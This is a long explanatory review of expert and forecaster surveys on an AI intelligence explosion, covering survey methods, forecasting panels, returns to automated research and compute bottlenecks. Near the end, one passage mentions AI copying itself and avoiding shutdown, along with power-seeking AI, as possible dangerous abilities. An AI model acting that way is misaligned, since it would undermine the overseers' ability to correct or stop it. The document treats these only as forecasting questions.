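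Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, raises a problem more relevant to the explosion questions. He told Scientific American that he read the survey and declined to take it, partly because some questions required him to assume that HLMI will exist. If other sceptics did the same, opinion influenced who responded despite the vague invitation. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have given the feedback argument 60% or less, counting them would lower the share above 60% only from 29% to about 25%. Sceptics who knew the earlier surveys and never opened this one could lower it further.

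Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the question carefully before they answer, and notes that nobody requires them to justify their predictions. A larger or more representative sample would not solve that problem.

### Ranges and round numbers

Recording credences in ranges loses detail, even when respondents have considered them carefully. In 2023, 23% of respondents chose the lowest range for the feedback argument, which includes credences of both 1% and 19%. Those are odds of 1 to 99 and 19 to 81, which differ by a factor of 23. The ends of the middle range, 41% and 60%, differ in odds by a factor of only about two. The ranges are equally wide in percentage points, but the extreme ones hide much larger disagreements about the strength of the evidence.

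The missing detail hardly affects the average. If everyone in the lowest range had answered 19% instead of 1%, the group's mean would be about four points higher. The detail matters much more for knowing how many researchers dismiss the argument outright and how many think an intelligence explosion is unlikely but worth preparing for.

Asking for exact percentages avoids this problem, but people round their answers. For the two questions about what follows HLMI, AI Impacts has published twelve medians since 2016, and all are multiples of ten, which would be unlikely if respondents used the whole scale. Rounding 53% to 50% does no harm, but someone who believes 7% might write 5% or 10%, and the second is twice the first. An answer of 50% can mean either that the person thinks the evidence is evenly balanced or that they have no idea.

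Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are the hardest to interpret. Most people who write 0% probably mean "very small". Taken literally, it would mean that no evidence could change their minds, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever you multiply them by. AI Impacts asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, research effort or other inputs. Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

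Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on the answer format. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, two formats produced estimates of the existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million. People who saw the odds of some rare events as examples gave much lower figures. The participants were college graduates, and AI researchers may be less affected by the format. But a researcher who answers "1%" for an intelligence explosion could still mean anything from a one-in-a-hundred chance to a belief that the idea is absurd.

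### The 23% that was not a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute made a different kind of mistake when it reported forecasts of a future vote as a 23% chance that the "rapid" scenario in its LEAP survey would happen. The survey offered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult research problems. In the rapid one, it speeds up research and also writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for AI's actual progress, and the average expert predicted 23% for the rapid one.

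One of the two errors critics found in the institute's original claim was that it overlooked how the closest of the three scenarios could still be a poor match for a panellist's view. Panellists could not answer "none of these", so someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have to choose that scenario.

The other error was to treat a share of votes as a probability. Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of winning the vote. A second panellist sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. The average share he expects is also 23%, but he could just as reasonably answer 0%, the most likely share, because the question did not specify whether to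 report the average or the most likely value.

Even if all the panellists reported averages, the probability of a rapid outcome would remain very uncertain. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario could put the chance that at least half will choose it anywhere from zero to 46%. To reach 46%, they would have to see a 46% chance that exactly half will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will.

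One of the report's authors at first defended the use of probabilities. No measurement can settle which scenario fits best, so the institute used the panel's later verdict as the correct answer, which also let it reward accurate forecasters. But the author agreed that the summary should have included the words "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had rewritten the result, and it now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

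If panellists reported averages, the 23% can also be read as the probability that a panellist picked at random will choose the rapid scenario in 2030. That differs from how likely panellists think an intelligence explosion is, because only one item in the scenario, the compression of years of research into days and weeks, comes close to describing one. Panellists could choose the scenario because its predictions about novels and cancer cures had come true, even if AI research itself had hardly accelerated.

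## How do the views of laboratory staff, academics, economists and practised forecasters differ?

A single figure for all AI researchers can hide differences between groups. In one set of interviews, staff at the leading AI companies took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. In a small survey, specialists in AI forecasting expected far larger consequences from rapid AI progress than superforecasters did. Both studies involved too few people to measure these gaps well. On a larger and more mixed panel, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts.

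### Laboratory staff and academics

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at a frontier AI company (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many of them thought it would make other risks worse, because faster progress brings every other danger sooner and leaves less time to prepare. But they were judging how bad the outcome could be, and someone who gives an explosion a 5% chance can consistently rank it among the most serious risks. The 20 out of 25 therefore can't be read as an 80% probability that an explosion will occur.

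Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. Field and colleagues write elsewhere that all but one acknowledged the possibility, so the exact number depends on how they sorted the answers. In 16 of the interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 14 people therefore doubted an explosion without ruling out self-improvement.

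The groups differed most clearly over the path to automated research. Most researchers at frontier companies thought steadily improving current methods would achieve it. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even people can't tell in advance which ideas will do so.

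However, a person's employer only roughly predicted their views. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A researcher at a frontier company thought that self-improvement was already under way but gradual, and that people exaggerate how sudden it is.

Views may also differ between countries, though the evidence is second-hand impressions from a handful of people. Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there, and a professor from China described the country's AI companies as focused on applications and profit. Participants made similar remarks about Germany and the United Kingdom.

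### Why they might disagree

Participants offered several explanations for the divide, including first-hand experience. A researcher who used to work at a frontier company recalled that people there had watched systems improve over several years and seen one objection after another turn out to be false. All the participants at frontier companies said they regularly discussed self-improvement at work, often with encouragement from their leaders. One PhD student thought that most AI researchers never think about the problem at all.

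Others pointed to self-selection, since people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave a university for a frontier laboratory. More sceptical participants added that these laboratories depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

Academic norms may push the other way, toward scepticism. AI has a long history of broken promises, and peer review rewards people for finding faults. One professor said academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. A PhD student said raising the subject risks being thought "a bit of a crackpot", and a laboratory researcher believed that academics worry about losing funding.

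If laboratory staff have seen relevant evidence that academics haven't, their views deserve more weight. But self-selection, commercial incentives and academic norms could produce the same divide even if everyone had seen the same evidence. Former laboratory staff might help to distinguish between these explanations, because they have the experience but no longer work for a laboratory. Their views on the path to automation were mixed. This is weak evidence, because there were only four of them, their experience may be out of date, and some may have left because they already disagreed with their colleagues.

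The study has other weaknesses. Ten participants came through professional contacts, including some made at a training programme for AI safety research, or through recommendations from earlier participants. Field and colleagues sought out people with contrary views, which helps to collect arguments but makes the counts less representative. The first author alone developed the categories for the answers, and an AI system sorted participants into the groups shown in the charts. The interviewer also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, before asking whether participants expected an explosion. Discussing such a vivid story first may have made the idea easier to imagine or reject.

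With so few people, even a large difference between the groups could be due to chance. Suppose six of the seven laboratory researchers expected an intelligence explosion, but only four of the nine academics did. If workplace were unrelated to opinion, at least six of the ten people who expected one would still be laboratory researchers about 12% of the time. The interviews are good evidence that people at the two kinds of institution talk about the subject differently, but weak evidence of how large the difference is.

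### AI specialists and superforecasters

The August 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which included the earlier question about a threefold speed-up, asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for probabilities. The specialists were not typical AI researchers. All eight had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and five had a relevant degree or experience of machine-learning research. The superforecasters had earned that title in a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence services or on a public forecasting platform.

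| Event | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress becomes three times faster for two years before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The difference between 20% and 8%, a factor of about three in odds, almost vanished under the assumption about month-long projects. A forecaster who gives a speed-up an 8% chance overall, and 18% on that assumption, can't consistently give the assumption itself more than about 44%, because

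0.18 × 0.44 ≈ 0.08,

which already accounts for the whole 8%. The specialists' estimate hardly moved, so they either expected AI systems to manage such projects anyway or thought that this would make little difference to the pace of progress.

METR asked both groups to suppose that AI systems surpassed people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. This gave neither group much new information, because many forecasters already expected it to happen by 2027. The groups disagreed again under the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the specialists thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Both groups thought a speed-up would most likely come from improvements made to models after their main training run, and considered a much faster build-up of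 physical computing power unlikely.

The groups disagreed most about what would happen to the rest of the world. METR asked about extreme events such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID. The groups' odds for such events differed by a factor of more than 40. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up did not close the gap. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the same proportional rise adds far fewer percentage points to a low estimate. For example, doubling an estimate of 0.5% brings it only to 1%, while doubling 18% brings it to 36%.

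The two groups' written explanations suggest that they imagined different scenarios. The specialists generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such effects, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. A superforecaster could therefore accept that automated research would speed up AI and still expect life outside the laboratories to change slowly.

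There were only eight specialists, so their median lies between the fourth and fifth answers, and recruiting one different person could have moved it a long way. On several questions, the participants' estimates differed by factors of thousands or more.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is larger and covers a wider range of people. Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the questions ask for a range as well as a best guess. For example, a panellist may give one value that she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and another that she thinks it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

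The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and the companies that do it. The eighth, in April and May 2026, covered longer-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives its results. The table shows median forecasts from both waves, except in the last row, which shows an average.

| Question | Wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
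|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of very large data centres at the end of 2030 (36 gigawatts in 2024) | 4 | 92 | 86 | 83 |
| Share of new staff at 15 top technology companies with a year's experience or less, end of 2040 | 4 | 7.8% | 10% | — |
| Year by which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 4 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 8 | 80% | 80% | — |
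| Year this happens, if it does | 8 | 2050 | 2047 | — |
| Year AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 8 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 8 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of these questions. After the fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that when the two groups disagreed, the experts usually predicted more progress. But in the eighth wave, the superforecasters expected both AGI and the eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did.

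The experts in the two studies also differ. In METR's pilot they were people who forecast AI progress, while LEAP's include economists and policy researchers who may spend little time on the subject. The institute's summaries of these two waves give one figure for all experts, so a median of 2050 would not show whether industry staff expected AGI much sooner than economists did.

Experts can also reach similar forecasts from opposite beliefs. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected the top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. Some panellists attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring. These two groups would respond very differently to evidence that AI was taking over research work.

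A forecaster can give a moderate median and still think there is a substantial chance of an explosion. Someone who sees a 20% chance of an explosion before 2030, and expects ordinary growth otherwise, will give a median close to ordinary growth, because the median is the middle of her range and the 20% appears only in the upper part. On one question about hard programming problems, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted that AI would solve at least 60% of them by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33%.

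The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

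Because these dates depend on that assumption, which the median expert thought 80% likely, they look earlier than an unconditional forecast would. Multiplying the medians gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance reaches 50% at about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. AGI in this sense also requires much more than automated AI research, so a person who expects AI to take over research in the 2030s need not object to a date in the 2050s. The forecasts don't reveal how fast panellists expect AI to improve before or after it.

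The impact question used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35%, and superforecasters gave them 31.5%. An intelligence explosion might well have an impact that large, but so might decades of steady progress. Among panellists who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20, so the gap between them roughly halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The public's average hardly changed.

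Superforecasters evidently do not dismiss serious harm from AI in general, though in the METR pilot they gave very low estimates for upheavals on a far larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in a later wave, from May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%.

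In the same wave, the institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. People who thought the risk was high and those who thought it was low agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first prompt governments to act.

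### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within them

Forecasts can be spread out for two reasons: people disagree with one another, and each person is unsure. The variance, the measure of spread introduced earlier, separates the two, because the variance of a whole group's forecasts is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of people's average forecasts + average variance of each person's own forecast.

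Suppose one person's forecast for AGI centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Combining the two with equal weight gives a forecast centred on 2050 with a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 years. Half the variance comes from disagreement, since each person's forecast centres ten years from 2050 (10² = 100). The other half comes from the uncertainty within each forecast (also 10² = 100). If both people came to agree on 2050 but were no surer of the date, the standard deviation would fall only to ten years.

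The ranges that LEAP publishes describe the typical expert's own uncertainty, not disagreement among experts. The range of 2039 to 2065 for AGI does not mean that a quarter of the experts expect it by 2039 and another quarter expect it after 2065. This 26-year range is much wider than the three-year gap between the experts' median date and the superforecasters', so knowing which group a person belongs to removes very little of the uncertainty.

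The same split works for yes-or-no questions, where a person with credence *p* has an uncertainty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The shares of the maximum variance calculated earlier are therefore the shares due to disagreement, about 27% for AI Impacts' 2023 question about the explosion argument and 52% for Müller and Bostrom's question about superintelligence within thirty years. The remaining 73% and 48% came from people's own uncertainty.

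### What economists are asked

Some prominent people predict that AI will cause upheaval and large-scale job losses, while others predict a modest rise in productivity at best. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, examines in more detail what top economists expect AI to do to the American economy and why. It also covers people who work in the AI industry and in AI policy, superforecasters and the public.

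A forecast about the economy is only indirect evidence of a person's credence in an intelligence explosion, because the effects of faster AI progress still have to reach factories, hospitals and offices. Consider two economists. One gives an explosion a 30% chance, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that it would quickly transform the economy. The other gives an explosion 5%, but thinks there is a 60% chance that it would. Both assign

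0.30 × 0.10 = 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03,

or 3%, to an economy transformed by an explosion. If they expect the same growth otherwise, their economic forecasts may be almost identical, although one thinks an explosion six times as likely as the other does. The superforecasters in METR's pilot made a similar distinction when they accepted some chance of a speed-up but almost none of extreme effects on society.

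Economists also have expertise directly relevant to the intelligence explosion itself. They have long studied how much extra research an industry needs to keep improving at the same rate, and the main calculations of whether automated AI research could keep speeding itself up use their models.

### A paper signed by people from both sides

One such calculation appears in the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. More than half of its 22 authors list a university affiliation, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Other authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Greek trade publication Infocom reports that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their companies.

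Chan and colleagues are fairly confident that AI systems are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are much more cautious about acceleration. They describe an intelligence explosion as possible, call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and give no probability.

Their calculation depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. When AI does all the research, better software increases the number of AI researchers, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growth in the workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

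On the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at the recent pace of improvement, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. This result assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that *r* stays the same, and that nothing else holds progress back.

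Chan and colleagues give reasons to doubt all of this. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, so the data do not rule out a slowdown. The historical estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly over the same period and may have caused some of the improvement in software. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true value could be higher. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and find no direct evidence on whether slow processes, such as months-long training runs, would limit the speed-up.

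The list of authors shows that some leading academics take an intelligence explosion as seriously as people at the frontier companies do. But these academics chose to sign, so their agreement doesn't show what a typical professor thinks. The authors may also disagree widely about how likely an explosion is, since someone who gives it a 10% chance and someone who gives it 90% could both sign a statement that it is possible and deserves urgent attention.

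## What do those who expect an explosion and those who doubt it disagree about?

People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it disagree mainly about whether AI can take over all of AI research, whether extra research keeps producing gains, whether a shortage of computing power would hold back progress, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Existing data don't settle any of these questions. Discussion may not help much either, since weeks or months of argument about the risks from AI barely changed either side's views in two forecasting exercises.

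### Returns to research

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats AI improving AI as one feedback loop among many, and one that leads to accelerating growth only under certain conditions.

For AI research, the condition is the one in Chan and colleagues' calculation, that the returns to research effort, *r*, exceed 1. More exactly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency (how much AI work the same chips can do) doubles when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before. The time per doubling therefore changes each time by a factor of

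2^(1/r) ÷ 2,

which is below 1 only if r is above 1.

With r = 1.4, each doubling needs 1.64 times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 82% as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 35% longer. This is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed, r = 1.4 | Months needed, r = 0.7 |
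|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Third | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 2.7 | 19.7 |
| *Total* | *21* | *59* |

Software becomes 32 times as efficient in less than two years in the first case, with progress still speeding up, and in about five years in the second, with progress slowing down.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a period of very fast progress. If full automation initially made research ten times faster, then even with r = 0.7, software efficiency would have to double more than five times, to about 40 times its starting level, before the pace fell to twice the old rate. Someone who doubts that the loop can sustain itself may still expect a large, temporary acceleration.

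Eth and Davidson (*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, 2025) conclude from past improvements in AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But in the estimates used by Chan and colleagues, the plausible range for r includes values above and below 1.

### The compute objection

Automated researchers need chips to run experiments, so a company with a million such researchers but only today's data centres might have far more ideas than it could test.

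Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute. This is roughly the percentage by which companies raise their compute per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps research.

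The difference is large when labour becomes plentiful. Suppose the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same, and the standard formula gives both inputs equal weight. With an elasticity of 2, effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no number of researchers could more than double it. At the lower elasticity, an explosion would require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

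Whitfill and Wu's data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model and got opposite answers.

In the baseline version, research depends on the raw amount of compute. As compute prices fell, companies used far more compute per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so chips and people look like good substitutes.

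The other version counts the experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, probably because they couldn't do without it, so the same history now suggests that researchers and compute are complements. The estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

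Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They took that fraction from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Because the fraction is fixed, the number of large experiments never changes in the data, although the second version of the model is supposed to measure the effect of that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

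The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Even perfect data from this period might be a poor guide to automated research, because no company has ever multiplied its research staff a thousandfold while its compute stayed fixed.

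The disagreement between the two versions rests on a question that people can investigate, which is whether small experiments reliably show what will work in the largest models. If they do, the baseline version is closer to the truth and compute is a weaker constraint. The answer could also change over time, because AI systems that were better than people at extrapolating from small experiments would get more out of the same chips. Eth and Davidson consider both the compute bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, and find possible workarounds for each. These are a reason not to treat either bottleneck as decisive, but the workarounds may not be good enough.

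### Research judgement and the last tasks

The returns condition applies in full only when AI does all the research, and sceptics doubt this will happen soon. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, says that common mistakes in forecasting AI include treating AI research as just programming or as just hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that improve a score.

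If programming takes up half the time on a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to eliminate 90% of the time, and a hundredfold speed-up requires 99%. A few tasks that are hard to automate can therefore limit how much the whole process speeds up. These probably include choosing which problem to work on and judging whether a surprising result is real. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues had this kind of task in mind when doubting that language models could redirect a field.

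The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. One reply is that the loop should strengthen as automation spreads. By the arithmetic above, raising the share of work that AI does instantly from 50% to 95% raises the possible speed-up from twofold to twentyfold. But that depends on the remaining tasks being automated too, and companies automate the easiest ones first. Naam's estimate is a strong objection to the view that an explosion has already begun, but a weaker one to Eth and Davidson's argument, which is about systems that have taken over the research completely.

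In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but doubts that automated research would quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field. He suspects that a system can only get good at solving problems if it has a source of those problems, and that the only such source is slow, expensive work in the real world. On this view, AI could become extraordinarily good at AI research inside a data centre without learning to run a hospital. Reed warns readers that his claims are bombastic. If he is right, his argument is a reason to think a sudden jump in general ability is less likely, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI research itself will accelerate.

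### How large and how fast

Even if the loop accelerates, it may run out of possible improvements before progress becomes dramatically faster. How much improvement is needed depends heavily on r. If r stays at 1.4, software has to become about 3,000 times as efficient before progress is ten times faster than at the start. If r stays at 1.1, software has to become 100 billion times as efficient. An r slightly above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration but might never produce anything people would call an explosion.

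*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) combines estimates of the returns to research, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. Both figures assume that AI has already automated AI research. Someone who gives that automation a 70% chance of happening, and accepts both estimates, would put the two outcomes at 42% and 14%.

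The distance to the limits is the most speculative of these inputs. To estimate it, the researchers interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then asked others to review the results. In a discussion of the work, one author agreed with critics that the true uncertainty is much larger than the model allows, and that a wider range would give more probability to the most dramatic explosions. The 20% could therefore be too low even if the rest of the model is right, though the compute objection is a reason to lower it.

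Ord (2026) challenges a different part of such models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by Forethought. The paper examines whether growth could become "singular", meaning it would reach infinity by a fixed date if nothing stopped it. In the usual equations, any growth faster than exponential does this. Few if any researchers expect AI to become infinitely capable, but researchers may still think such an equation describes part of AI's progress.

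Ord points out that the usual equations treat progress as continuous, whereas a new AI system can only help build its successor once it exists. He calls the time between one system and its successor the generation time. However much each system improves on the last, growth can become singular only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks this is very unlikely. An AI system might improve the tools around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months and new ways of making chips can take decades.

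In the earlier example, redesigns take 12, 6, 3 … months, so all of them fit into two years. With a minimum generation time of two months, only four fit. If each one doubles the system's ability, the system is 16 times as capable after two years. But it then completes six redesigns a year, so its ability grows 64-fold every year until it approaches some other limit.

Ord's argument therefore makes unbounded growth less likely without ruling out an intelligence explosion. He thinks progress could accelerate from a human pace to a much faster machine pace and then level off, and he notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year. He also regards models based only on efficiency as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could use their research to become more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. His results matter more for how to read the evidence,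 since a measured r above 1 supports an explosion, but returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will remain explosive. The length of each generation also matters.

### From premises to a credence

We can trace a person's credence in an explosion to these premises if they assign each premise a probability assuming the earlier premises are true. Here are two imaginary researchers as an example.

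| Premise | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over all AI research within 15 years | 80% | 50% |
| Compute does not prevent acceleration | 70% | 40% |
| Returns to research are high enough | 70% | 40% |
| There is enough room for a tenfold speed-up | 80% | 50% |
| *All four* | *31%* | *4%* |

The two researchers differ by only 30 percentage points on each premise, but the believer's final credence is nearly eight times the sceptic's. They could both be reasonable about every premise and still end up this far apart. The table also shows where new evidence would matter. If an experiment convinced the sceptic that compute is no obstacle, her credence would rise from 4% to 10%, still far below the believer's.

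A calculation like this can easily come out too low. Listing more premises lowers the product, and people often forget to raise their estimates for later premises when assuming the earlier ones are true. The calculation also leaves out other routes, such as a large initial speed-up with r below 1, or a loop in which AI helps to make more chips.

### Does discussion close the gap?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether people who disagree about the risks from AI can persuade one another. Neither exercise was about an intelligence explosion, and someone can expect an explosion and think it will go well, or fear a catastrophe from AI that improves slowly. The exercises are still the best available evidence on how discussion affects this kind of disagreement, because they involve many of the same arguments about speed and novelty.

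The first was a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

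Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, particularly about distant events, where they risked no embarrassing feedback. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. But the difference between long-range and short-range forecasts can be explained without bias, since anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in twenty years should make unremarkable forecasts for next year. Participants' failure to change their minds doesn't prove bias either, because people who already know the other side's arguments have little reason to be persuaded by hearing them again.

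The institute's second exercise, in April and May 2023, was smaller and more intensive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks. All the concerned participants were experts in the field, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

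| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the groups narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. In odds, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Many participants also said that the project's arguments were not what changed their minds.

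Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The sample is a more serious limitation, because the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants. Two ordinary AI researchers with credences of 10% and 40% might influence each other more.

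Participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would take a real demonstration much more seriously than a theoretical argument, while the concerned group would worry less if years of further progress produced no such abilities. But the institute expected one of its best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Most cruxes that mattered to one group mattered less to the other. The concerned group wanted to know about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

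Despite their different forecasts of catastrophe, both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This question was the closest that either exercise came to asking about an intelligence explosion. The answers suggest that the groups disagreed more about how quickly other changes would follow than about whether AI would match people.

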